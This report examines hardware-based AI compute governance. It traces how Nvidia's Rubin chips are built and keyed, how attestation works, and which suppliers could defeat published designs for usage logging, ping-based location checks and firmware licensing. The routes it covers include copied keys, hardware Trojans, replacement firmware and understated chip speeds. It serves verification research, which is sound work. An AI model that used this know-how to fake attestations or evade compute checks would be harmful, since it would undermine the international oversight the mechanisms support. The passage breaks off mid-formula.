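# Whom hardware-based AI compute governance must trust when chips are made in several countries

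## How AI chips are made and how a chip proves its identity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that AI models need. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Inspectors can also count chips far more easily than programs, so researchers who want enforceable rules on AI have looked to the chips. This approach is called compute governance. In hardware-based compute governance, the chip itself supplies some of the evidence or helps enforce the rules.

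Proposals of this kind have three aims. The first is to verify how a chip is used, by having it record what it has run so that an outsider can compare the record with what the owner declared. The second is to verify where the chip is, by having it give evidence of its location so that a diverted chip shows up as missing. The third is to license the chip's operation, so that it works, or works at full speed, only while it holds a valid permit from some authority.

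All three would be useful to states that distrust each other. If two governments agreed to limit AI training, each would gain by cheating while the other complied, and each would be reluctant to let the other's inspectors read its companies' models and data. If chips produced reports that their owners could not falsify, each side could check the other with less intrusion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four include checks built into the chip, three include licences that the chip's own low-level software enforces, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Where verification cannot give assurance, the fallback is to switch the hardware off, so reliable checks would allow permitted work to continue. Below, the Prover is the party whose chips are inspected, and the Verifier is the party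 that inspects them.

The Verifier's evidence comes from a machine that many other firms designed, manufactured and loaded with keys. Some of those firms may be in the Prover's country, and some in the Verifier's. A trusted party is any party whose dishonesty could break the guarantee without anyone noticing. The term does not imply that the party is honest or dishonest, and a trusted party may be a firm that one of the two governments would never have chosen.

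### From licensed block to working server

The industry has no standard list of production stages, as Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at a 2024 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). Areno's own list, in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020), divides a component's life into concept, design, integration, fabrication, testing, provisioning and deployment. The stages can overlap, and the whole sequence occurs once for the chip, again for the component that carries it and again for the complete system. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) adopted the list for NIST in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* and added an end-of-life stage, because discarded chips often return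 to the market inside new equipment.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a convenient example of these stages. Nvidia ships it in a refrigerator-sized rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park Ji-eun, 2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24, reported that shipments had passed 1,000 racks, or about 72,000 GPUs, a month by December 2026. Nvidia owns none of the plants that make these GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report*, outside suppliers carry out wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. The table combines the suppliers in that report with those NVIDIA listed in a November 2026 announcement and in its account of its Taiwanese partners. Some of them serve several Nvidia products, so a firm in the table may not handle every Rubin chip.

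| Stage | Firms that Nvidia names | Home country of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Design and integration | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States |
| Package substrates | Kinsus, UMTC, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Taiwan, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor | Taiwan, Taiwan, United States |
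| Chip testing | KYEC | Taiwan |
| Board and server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Pegatron | Taiwan, with plants in other countries |

Chip designers depend on other companies' software and files before any chip is made. *ZTEE*, an essay by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots on how far users can trust secure chips, describes the usual design process. Engineers write the chip's logic as code. Design software converts the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout file, which is in effect a layered picture of the chip. A handful of vendors supply most of this software, the largest being the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and a licence costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. The foundry supplies a design kit containing the basic building blocks that its factory can print.

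IP licensors sell ready-made circuit designs, or "IP blocks", that designers build into their chips. According to Flashbots, the designer usually owns most of the chip's logic but often licenses parts such as the memory controller or the clock circuits, typically from Cadence, Synopsys, Rambus or SiFive. The licence terms forbid publication, which is one reason outsiders rarely see a complete design. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* states that the company has licensed technology from third parties and expects to continue doing so, but the statement does not name the blocks or the licensors. Since licensing is common in the industry, the Rubin GPU probably contains some licensed blocks, but a Verifier would have to get the list from Nvidia.

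Integration joins the licensed blocks to the designer's own. Designers license blocks because tested versions already exist for many functions. Nvidia has about 31,000 research and development staff, and its total workforce is spread across 38 countries, so even the single entry "designer" may cover engineers under several governments.

The foundry then turns the layout file into masks, patterned plates that each carry one layer of the design, and uses them to print the layers in turn onto a silicon wafer. Nvidia's platform uses two TSMC processes, 5nm and 3nm, which are labels for successive generations of manufacturing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers. They count this concentration as an advantage because a few sites are easier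 to monitor, but it also leaves a Verifier who distrusts one of these firms with hardly any alternative supplier.

Memory comes through a separate supply chain. Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, and a full rack holds 576. Each stack consists of several memory chips placed on top of one another. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory.

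Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a small base called a substrate. Nvidia uses a TSMC method called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The trade outlet I-Connect007 reported in late 2025 that all of TSMC's plants for this method were in Taiwan, so even wafers made in the United States would probably go overseas for packaging. Amkor was building a packaging plant in Arizona that might open in 2027 or 2028. Where a wafer was made is therefore only part of the chip's route, since a chip described as "made in America" can be sent across the Pacific for packaging and then shipped back.

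Testing checks that each finished chip meets its specification. Rekhi and colleagues consider it critical for security as well as quality, because testers also look for hidden circuits, and a dishonest tester could let unchecked chips into the market. Areno adds that falsified test results can hide a change someone else made earlier. According to Flashbots, as many as ten parties have access to a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps.

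Working chips of the same design are much alike until provisioning, which gives each one its own identity. Someone loads the chip with standard data, which is the same for a whole product line, and with sensitive data such as secret keys. In a common practice called key injection, a party creates the key outside the chip and then writes it in, for instance by burning a pattern of tiny fuses. That party can keep a copy, so it matters who provisions a chip and where. Some designs avoid this risk by having the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, as Apple does in the secure processor of its phones and computers. NVIDIA (2026) announced the production of Vera Rubin with a list of more than twenty system builders and other partners, but did not mention where the keys enter the chip or who handles them.

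The chip also needs firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. The designer normally signs each approved version with a private key, and the chip accepts only versions with a valid signature. Whoever holds that key can issue new firmware that changes how chips behave, even years after they leave the factory. Areno warns that an attacker could replace firmware during delivery if it is unsigned or if the chip does not check the signature.

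Assembly involves far more places. Nvidia's suppliers for Vera Rubin work in more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partner firms in Taiwan alone. Most of these suppliers make components such as cables, cooling parts and circuit boards, and never handle a secret key. Some of the work has moved closer to American customers. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* describes a Wistron plant in Texas that makes boards for the previous generation, with a second line intended for Vera Rubin boards.

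After assembly, the servers pass through distributors, system integrators and other resellers, and many end customers never deal with Nvidia directly. The *2026 Annual Report* acknowledges that new and used products may also reach an unauthorised grey market. Government rules can add further steps. A February 2026 US licence for sales of the older H200 chip to certain Chinese customers requires each chip to be inspected in the United States before shipment. For a Chinese buyer, this inspection is another point at which a foreign party has access to the hardware.

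### From secret key to signed report

A Verifier in another country cannot open the chip or watch it run, but it can ask for attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it is running. The statement relies on a root of trust, the small part of the chip that contains the secret key and the circuits for using it. Attestation has five steps. The details vary between products, and most use more than one key, but the logic is the same.

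1. During provisioning the chip receives or creates a secret key, *sk*. The manufacturer records the matching public key, *pk*. Anyone who has *pk* can check a signature made with *sk*, but cannot produce one.
2. When the power comes on, secure boot begins. Code that the factory fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, and each piece then checks the next. Firmware without an approved signature does not start.
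3. The chip computes a fingerprint *m* of the firmware that it has loaded, a short number that would change if the firmware changed. The Verifier sends a fresh random number *n*, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The chip combines them into a report *R* = (*m*, *n*) and computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *R*).
4. An attestation service, which the manufacturer often runs itself, looks up *pk* in a database compiled during production. If the key is on the list and the firmware is acceptable, the service issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip of that model.
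5. The Verifier checks the certificate, confirms that *n* is the number it sent, compares *m* with the approved firmware, and tests whether Verify(*pk*, *R*, *s*) gives "valid".

The approved firmware can then attest to the software that runs on top of it in the same way. A usage meter or licence check would probably be part of this software, so any weakness in the earlier steps would affect it too.

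If the signature scheme used in the final check is sound, nobody without *sk* can produce a valid *s* in any realistic amount of time. A valid signature therefore shows that something holding *sk* signed *R*, but the Verifier wants to know whether a genuine, unaltered Rubin GPU is running firmware *m*. The signature can't establish this, because it would be just as valid if the signer held *sk* but wasn't a GPU.

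Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, sets out what else a user of today's secure processors has to assume. There are six assumptions:

- The design does what the chip maker claims.
- The factory built that design and not a variant of it.
- Nobody learned the root key during manufacture.
- Nobody with physical access to the chip can extract the key cheaply or easily afterwards.
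- The chip does not leak secrets while it computes, for example through its power consumption.
- Nobody can forge an attestation, which requires among other things that the manufacturer does not know the attestation keys.

Suppliers control the chip's design, its manufacture and the creation of its key. Whether the key is extracted or leaked depends on whoever physically holds the chip, which under an international agreement would be the Prover. A signature cannot test the assumptions made about the suppliers or the Prover, because it would look the same if one of them were false.

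Flashbots considers the creation of the key and the attestation service the most obvious weaknesses. A supplier with a copy of *sk* could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and so could an attestation service that issued false certificates. Under an AI agreement, either could produce a report with a valid signature and an approved fingerprint that described a compliant chip, while the real chip did something else or did not exist. Which suppliers could do this depends partly on how the industry divides the work. Intel designs and manufactures its own secure processors and runs the attestation service for them, whereas a company without factories, such as Nvidia, shares the work with others.

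### Altered circuits, tampering and confidential computing

Even if nobody has copied the key and the attestation service is honest, the Verifier still relies on the chip's circuits to behave as designed. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to those circuits during design or manufacture. It might be meant to disable the chip, leak secrets, or make the chip misbehave when it receives a certain signal. According to Rekhi and colleagues, a Trojan can enter the chip itself only before packaging, during design, integration or manufacturing. Areno uses a wider definition that includes circuits added to the printed circuit board and lookalike components swapped in for genuine ones. Under that definition, the firms that assemble servers could also introduce a Trojan, even if they never alter a chip.

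Ordinary testing is a poor defence against a Trojan that stays inactive until it receives a rare input. Areno considers it statistically impossible in most cases to test every input on a component, and a rough calculation supports this. A circuit with only 100 independent on-off inputs has 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and a modern accelerator is far more complicated.

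A Trojan is a physical change to the chip, so an inspector with a good enough microscope and a reliable reference design may be able to find it. Inspection can't reveal whether somebody kept a copy of a chip's key, because the chip is identical either way. Flashbots therefore treats the two problems separately, with inspection for altered circuits and a different way of creating keys to address copying.

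Chips can be protected against later interference by making them tamper-resistant, meaning hard to alter, or tamper-evident, meaning hard to alter without leaving signs that an inspector can find. Tamper resistance only makes an attack more difficult, but it does so even if nobody inspects the chip again. Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody inspects the chip and knows what an untouched one should look like. Bellemare defines tamper evidence precisely for the physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that no factory can control or repeat. If Π(*x*) is the circuit's response to an input *x*, the circuit is tamper-evident when physical alteration turns Π into some Π′ such that, with high probability, Π(*x*) ≠ Π′(*x*) for at least one *x*. This definition covers interference after manufacture. If a factory built the surrounding chip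 wrongly from the start, there are no earlier, correct responses for comparison.

Many of these parts are already sold in confidential-computing products. A confidential-computing processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area, where the machine's owner cannot read or interfere with them, and uses attestation to give a remote customer evidence that the protection is on. The customer is usually a company that rents servers from a cloud provider and does not want the provider to see its data. NVIDIA sells Vera Rubin with this protection across the whole rack and says that its attestation ensures "the system is tamper-proof". Attestation cannot show that, because a signed report gives evidence about a key and firmware, and a chip with altered circuits could sign the same report.

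The opponent is also different. Bellemare points out that the commercial products of 2024 did not claim to protect against physical attacks, and that some users therefore ran the chips only at a cloud provider they trusted to keep attackers away from the machines. An AI agreement between rival states would have no such trusted party, because whoever controls the building is the one under inspection.

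## What the published proposals assume about each supplier

Attestation lets a chip sign a report about its identity and firmware, but each aim of compute governance requires more than that. A chip that reports its use must keep an accurate record of its work, and a licensed chip must actually stop when its licence runs out. Outside servers must be able to time a chip's replies to check its location. Researchers have published designs for all three in enough detail to ask which firm could break each step unnoticed. Most treat the chip's owner as the likely cheat and discuss dishonest suppliers only briefly.

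### Recording what a chip has run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to find out whether anyone has trained a model that an agreement forbids. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion called a shard. At any moment, a shard's contents depend on all the training done so far, so a copy can later show which training run the chip took part in.

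1. At random moments the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the shard, *ω*, to storage that the Prover controls.
2. The firmware computes a hash, *h* = H(*ω*), which serves as the shard's fingerprint. It saves *h* in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs *h* with the chip's key and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
3. The Prover keeps a transcript of each training run, *T* = (*M*, *D*, *W*), where *M* is the settings, *D* is the training data in order and *W* is a series of saved weights. At this stage the Verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
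4. The Verifier selects chips from a register of owners. For each one, inspectors confirm the serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The Prover must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, they repeat short stretches of the training, from saved weights *W*<sub>*i*</sub> to *W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>. The repeated result *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> must satisfy ‖*W*<sub>*i*+*k*</sub> − *W*′<sub>*i*+*k*</sub>‖ < *ε*, where *ε* allows for small differences that occur even between honest runs.
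6. On the same cluster, they check whether the training described in the transcript broke the agreed rules.

The Prover's data and models stay only on the Prover's own computers and the shared cluster. In one of Shavit's examples, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so 10,000 chips would save about 30,000 snapshots in a month.

Firmware carries out steps 1 and 2, so whoever signs it could falsify the record. Shavit expects chipmakers to sign only firmware that keeps the log, but mentions in a footnote that a chipmaker might collude with the Prover to add a hidden way to turn off the log. The later steps could then be done correctly and still find nothing, because they examine only what the chip has saved. If the chipmaker ever signed a version without logging, the chip must not be able to go back to it, and the Verifier needs evidence that the Prover did not wait until just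 before the inspection to install the version that logs.

The designer and the foundry supply the circuits that enforce these rules, including the permanent serial number and the protected memory. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can get past its protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to look for physical damage. But a chip that left the factory with the wrong circuits might show no damage. Shavit considers a full answer to supply-chain attacks beyond the paper's scope, but recommends open-source roots of trust as one useful measure.

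The provisioner matters most when the chip sends its hashes over a network, because somebody with a copy of the chip's key could then sign hashes from a different, permitted training run.

Step 4 also depends on the factories for a complete register, because an unregistered chip will never be inspected. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments count the chips as they leave the production lines, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14nm or below, the size needed for efficient AI training. The unfinished chips then go to packaging plants, which are more numerous. If some disappear on the way, the last recorded holder is responsible under the scheme. A foundry could defeat the count by running an unrecorded batch, or a packager by reporting good chips as scrap.

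The shared cluster in step 5 is also made of chips, so both governments need to trust its suppliers too. It can be fairly small, because it repeats only parts of each training run. The scheme could fail even if every supplier were honest, because the comparison is less secure than the formula suggests. Other researchers have forged transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test. Shavit says a sound test must almost always accept true transcripts and make forging one that passes take an impractical amount of computing, but leaves finding such a test to later research.

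### When the designer may be dishonest

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder case, in which a government could direct the designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and chip users under its influence to work together against the Verifier. The RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Only one relies on security features inside the AI chips. The others use devices attached from outside, such as network taps, or rely on people, for instance through staff interviews.

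The on-chip method differs from Shavit's snapshots. Whenever the Prover starts a job, it declares whether the job trains a model or runs an existing one, and where in memory the weights and data are. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data on the chip. The chip then signs a certificate that connects the finished model to the code and data that produced it. Because the Prover might hide a certificate, the chip could keep a protected count of how many it has issued, or the Verifier could add up the computing that all the certificates account for and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. The method depends on secure boot, which must always be on or at least leave evidence if someone turns it off.

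Researchers in hardware security often assume that the factory, or the firm that assembles and tests the chip, may be dishonest, but they less often assume this of the designer. An honest designer's files show what the chip should look like, so an inspector can compare the chip with them. If the designer is dishonest, the inspector has no such reference. Baker and colleagues list four problems that result.

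Somebody has to create each chip's private key securely, and the designer normally has the authority to approve firmware updates. Baker and colleagues say there must be a secure way to revoke that authority, and suggest that the Verifier could take over approving firmware. Revoking a stolen chip key also limits the damage, but the Verifier has to know or suspect that someone has stolen it.

The design itself may contain a backdoor, so an inspector would need to establish both that the manufactured chip matches the design and that the design is clean. To check the design, Baker and colleagues suggest testing by expert attackers and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They rate both as technically ambitious, and formal verification becomes very laborious for complex circuits. Checking only a small security block would be easier, although the Verifier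 would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on that block. According to the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed, a separate block of this kind would improve security, but leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's did not have one and used a processor that also had other functions.

Attestation also needs a trustworthy reference value, the approved firmware fingerprint, which usually comes from the designer. If the designer approved faulty firmware, its fingerprint would match and the chip would pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier create the reference together by simulating a correct start-up on equipment that keeps each side's secrets. This shifts the need for trust to that equipment, which they acknowledge is secure only if the Verifier has other reasons to trust it. Malicious firmware might also report a false fingerprint of itself, so an inspector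 may have to directly read the memory that holds the first firmware to run.

The last problem is that a designer might understate a chip's speed. Suppose the stated figure is *P* operations per second and the real one is *P*(1 + *δ*). The Verifier expects *N* chips to complete *N* × *P* × *t* operations in time *t*, so the Prover can account for all of them and still have *N* × *P* × *δ* × *t* left over. With 10,000 chips and a true speed 25 per cent above the stated one, the hidden capacity would equal 2,500 chips at the stated speed. Nobody would need to alter a circuit or copy a key. The Verifier could check the stated speed approximately by comparing the chip with familiar models. For an exact check, it would examine the circuits to find how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately.

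Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip methods could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing but face severe, unsolved security problems. They report Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in the confidential-computing and root-of-trust products of Intel and AMD. Both firms wanted these products to be secure, so a Verifier needs the designer to be competent as well as honest. The Verifier would also struggle to tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. Firmware updates can repair some faults but usually not those in the circuits, and a serious circuit fault could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

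### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks require less of the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development (2025)* describes them as a way for owners to show that their chips have not gone to a prohibited buyer. The most detailed early design is in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They rejected satellite positioning because the signal may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and because researchers had faked it with equipment costing about $200. They chose ping-based location verification, which times the chip's signed reply to calculate the farthest away it could be.

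1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes the round-trip time, *t*.
4. The Verifier calculates the chip's greatest possible distance, *D*, from *D* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light.
5. Other landmarks repeat the measurement. Each result puts the chip somewhere within a circle, and the true position must lie where the circles overlap.

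The distance is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.02 seconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.02 / 2 = 3,000 km away. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 km per second, which lowers the limit to about 2,000 km. The 3,000 km limit holds however the signal travelled, but the 2,000 km limit assumes that it went through fibre and did not travel faster by radio.

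The larger figure has a practical drawback. Routers delay replies, and cables rarely follow the shortest route, so a chip in a permitted place may seem too far away to pass. From limited trials with real connection times, IAPS estimated that this could happen in more than half of cases. It also cites an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which by the formula allows a distance of more than 53,000 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that measurement would not rule out any location. A landmark is useful only if it is close to the chip and has a good connection.

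The method works best for ruling out locations. If a landmark is 1,000 km from the nearest restricted territory, a reply within 6.6 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in that territory. Delaying the reply doesn't help an owner pass this test, because it only makes the chip look farther away.

Step 2 depends on the suppliers because the response time limits only the distance to whichever device signed the reply. If someone had copied the chip's key, a device near the landmark could answer for a chip on another continent, and the calculated distance would be correct for that device but not for the chip. IAPS acknowledges that the whole method depends on the chip keeping its key secret. The provisioner must therefore not keep a copy of the key, the designer and foundry must not build a chip that leaks it, and the firmware signer must not approve software that lets other devices use it.

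When the landmark starts the timer, the Verifier does not have to trust the chip to measure anything. IAPS also describes a version in which the chip's message includes the current time. The Verifier would then have to trust the chip's clock and the firmware that reads it.

The landmark operators must also be honest. IAPS cites earlier work in which controlling a third of the landmarks was enough to move the calculated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside the Prover's territory give more precise results, but the Prover could interfere with them most easily. IAPS puts difficult treaty cases in its most demanding category, where opponents have large resources and do not mind being caught, and it considers provably secure hardware or software necessary for that category. It expects its own scheme to raise the cost of smuggling and catch some careless cheats.

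### Licences and the firmware key

In a 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues proposed offline licensing, a permit system for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version in which the chip drops to 1 per cent of its usual performance when the licence expires. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) sketched a security module that would block any chip without valid firmware and an up-to-date licence. Petrie (2024) built on the RAND and CNAS reports in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, working out a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

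Each licence contains a chip's identity number *d*, a licence number *i*, an allowance of clock cycles *a*, and a signature *s* made with the regulator's private key. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence that meets four conditions:

- *d* is the chip's own identity number.
- *i* is higher than the number of any licence the chip has used before.
- *a* is a reasonable amount, for instance not a negative number.
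- The signature is valid, meaning that Verify(*pk*<sub>R</sub>, (*d*, *i*, *a*), *s*) gives "valid", where *pk*<sub>R</sub> is the regulator's public key.

The chip records *i* so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds *a* to its remaining allowance. The allowance falls with every clock cycle, and at zero the chip stops and checks for another licence. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles per second would use up in just under six days.

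Short licences would let a regulator stop a chip quickly, but the chip needs secure memory to record each one. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of such memory. If a chip had 100, used one for each licence and lasted five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

Petrie does not name a regulator but argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, since they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. A dishonest regulator could secretly issue extra licences to its own side or refuse them for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group, to reduce the danger from a leaked key. If the regulators came from different governments, no government could issue a licence alone.

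The chipmaker could still bypass all the regulators. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts it because the chipmaker signed that firmware. A new version could contain a different regulator's key or omit the licence check. Adding more regulators would not help, because the chip would no longer check for their signatures. Petrie recognises that somebody might steal the chipmaker's signing key or that an employee might insert a backdoor.

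Detecting the replacement firmware depends on attestation. The firmware should have a different fingerprint, but the Verifier can recognise the difference only with a reference value from someone other than the dishonest signer. Licence applications would not reveal the replacement, since the owner could apply as usual. The chipmaker could also sign a version with a serious flaw by mistake, and owners who do not update could exploit that flaw indefinitely. Petrie recommends a review by auditors with no ties to the chipmakers, because a chipmaker may prioritise keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

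A later design by Petrie, which Ansari summarises, puts the licence check into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small blocks each control a necessary part of the chip, and the regulator's public key is stored in memory that nobody can change after manufacture. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's older H100 chip. The firmware signer could not replace the key, but the designer and foundry would determine which key went into the chip and whether the blocks stopped an unlicensed chip from working, so a Verifier would have to inspect circuits as well as firmware.

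A country that relies on imported chips might also object to licensing because it lets a foreign authority switch them off, an objection that the other two aims mostly avoid. Baker and colleagues offer a milder arrangement, in which a known group of the Prover's own chips approves the licences while the Verifier watches their communications. The Verifier could then see which chips received licences, which would make it harder to hide chips, but it could not switch chips off by refusing licences.

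### Each supplier's power over the three mechanisms

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from design through manufacturing. They found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommend combining several. A draft on provisioning from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) classifies how manufacturers install keys in devices and protect the private keys they hold. It gives a Verifier consistent terms for asking what a provisioner does, but does not judge which method is safest.

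The table shows the damage one dishonest supplier could do if all the others were honest. Many entries follow from the steps above rather than from observed cases. The last column lists checks that researchers have proposed, whether or not anyone now carries them out.

| Supplier | Usage records | Location | Licensing | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP licensor | A faulty licensed block could corrupt the record or leak the chip's key. | A leaked key could let another device answer for the chip. | A faulty block could keep the chip running without a licence. | Baker and colleagues propose disclosing the design and testing it for flaws. |
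| Designer | The chip could leave work out of its record, or false performance figures could hide spare capacity. | The design could leak the key. | The design could include a way past the licence check. | Baker and colleagues propose design review, formal verification and comparison with familiar chips. |
| Foundry | Altered circuits could falsify the record, and unreported chips would escape it. | Altered circuits could leak the key, and nobody would ping an unreported chip. | Altered circuits could ignore an expired licence. | Baker and colleagues propose examining sample chips and overseeing production. Shavit proposes counting output. |
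| Packager and tester | Altered chips could pass inspection, and "scrapped" chips could stay in use. | A chip missing from the register would never receive a ping. | A chip with a broken licence check could pass its tests. | Shavit proposes secure transport and a record of every holder. |
| Provisioner | A copied key could sign false records. | A copied key could answer from another place. | Chips with the same identity number could share a licence. | Baker and colleagues propose secure key generation and revocation. IRTF classifies methods of protecting keys. |
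| Firmware signer | New firmware could stop recording or record selectively. | New firmware could let another device use the key. | New firmware could accept false licences or need none. | Petrie proposes outside review. Baker and colleagues propose independent reference values and revocation. |

The checks differ in when a Verifier can use them. Inspectors can examine a suspicious chip long after it left the foundry if they have a reliable design to compare it with. They can also read and test firmware later if the Prover keeps every version. Checking provisioning is useful only while someone is creating the key, because copying the key leaves no trace on the finished chip.

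Packagers and testers appear less often in the proposals than designers or foundries. Shavit treats packaging mainly as a stage where chips could go missing. Baker and colleagues include assembly companies among the possible adversaries, but their detailed list covers untrusted designers. A Verifier relying on either design would therefore need separate rules for testing and scrap.

### How ready the mechanisms are

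In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, while those that "require R&D" seem possible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The following mechanisms are the closest to the designs above.

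| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Measuring operations inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving which training run took place | Requires R&D |
| Attesting to a workload through confidential computing | Requires R&D for use in governance |
| Register of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Ping-based location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
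| Attestation with cryptographic licences | Near-term with commercial technology; requires R&D against hostile states |
| Licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote switch-off | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

Ansari rated confidential computing low partly because the protection did not yet extend across several GPUs. That rating needs an update because Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection removes part of the objection, although a rack holds far fewer chips than a leading training run needs.

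Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware prototype would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. This is compatible with Ansari's rating for licences because the two considered different opponents. Petrie wanted a quick measure that would make smuggling and theft harder, and accepted that physical attacks could defeat it. Ansari asks whether a mechanism would hold against a state with its own chip laboratories.

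Software for ping-based checks is close to use, yet it depends on the same secret key as the less mature mechanisms, so readiness on this scale does not measure how many suppliers a Verifier must trust. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips when the attacker is a state, because altering thousands of chips one by one is impractical, while a single change during design or production could affect them all.

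Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and the new chips another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He warns that the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few firms, which makes it practical to require such features at all, may not last much longer than that.

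## Which dishonest supplier could do most harm, and whether spreading production across countries helps

A Verifier with few inspectors has to decide which suppliers to check first, and has little past experience to guide it. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study of chip supply chains for the German government's Cyberagentur, reports no confirmed hardware Trojan outside research, and adds that a company that found one might keep it secret to protect its business. Experts therefore rely on threat analysis. They look at what each supplier knows and has access to, and infer what it could do if it were dishonest.

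### NIST's ranking for hardware Trojans

In June 2025 Rekhi and colleagues published a NIST framework for threats that involve collusion, meaning cooperation between dishonest people at different stages of the supply chain. It has five steps:

1. Decide what the attacker wants, for instance to disable a chip or steal its design.
2. Identify a technical threat that would achieve this.
3. Find the stages at which someone could carry it out.
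4. Judge how severe the threat becomes when attackers at several stages collude.
5. Choose which stages to secure, given the cost.

In step 4, the analyst rates severity from 0 to 10. The case where all the relevant attackers collude scores 10, and the analyst then removes one attacker and rates the severity again. For Trojans inside the chip, the relevant attackers are the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer.

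| Parties that collude | Severity |
|---|---|
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator, without the manufacturer | 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer, without the designer | 6 |

NIST ranks a dishonest designer above a dishonest manufacturer because removing the designer lowers the score more. The integrator ranks between the two. A designer knows the chip's internals and can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to hit by chance. A manufacturer starts from a finished layout and has to add hardware to it, which makes the Trojan easier to find. Collusion raises the severity because it leads to more Trojans, which makes inspectors more likely to miss one.

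The scale ranks the combinations but does not measure the distance between them, so a score of 8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of success, or a third more damage than a score of 6. Rekhi and colleagues chose a relative scale because one analyst may care most about how long an attack takes and another about how likely it is to work.

Hensoldt Cyber used a formula instead, and at first sight its results look different. It scores the effort *E* and the impact *I* of a Trojan made for one particular chip:

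*E* = *κ* / *τ* and *I* = *τ* × *δ*

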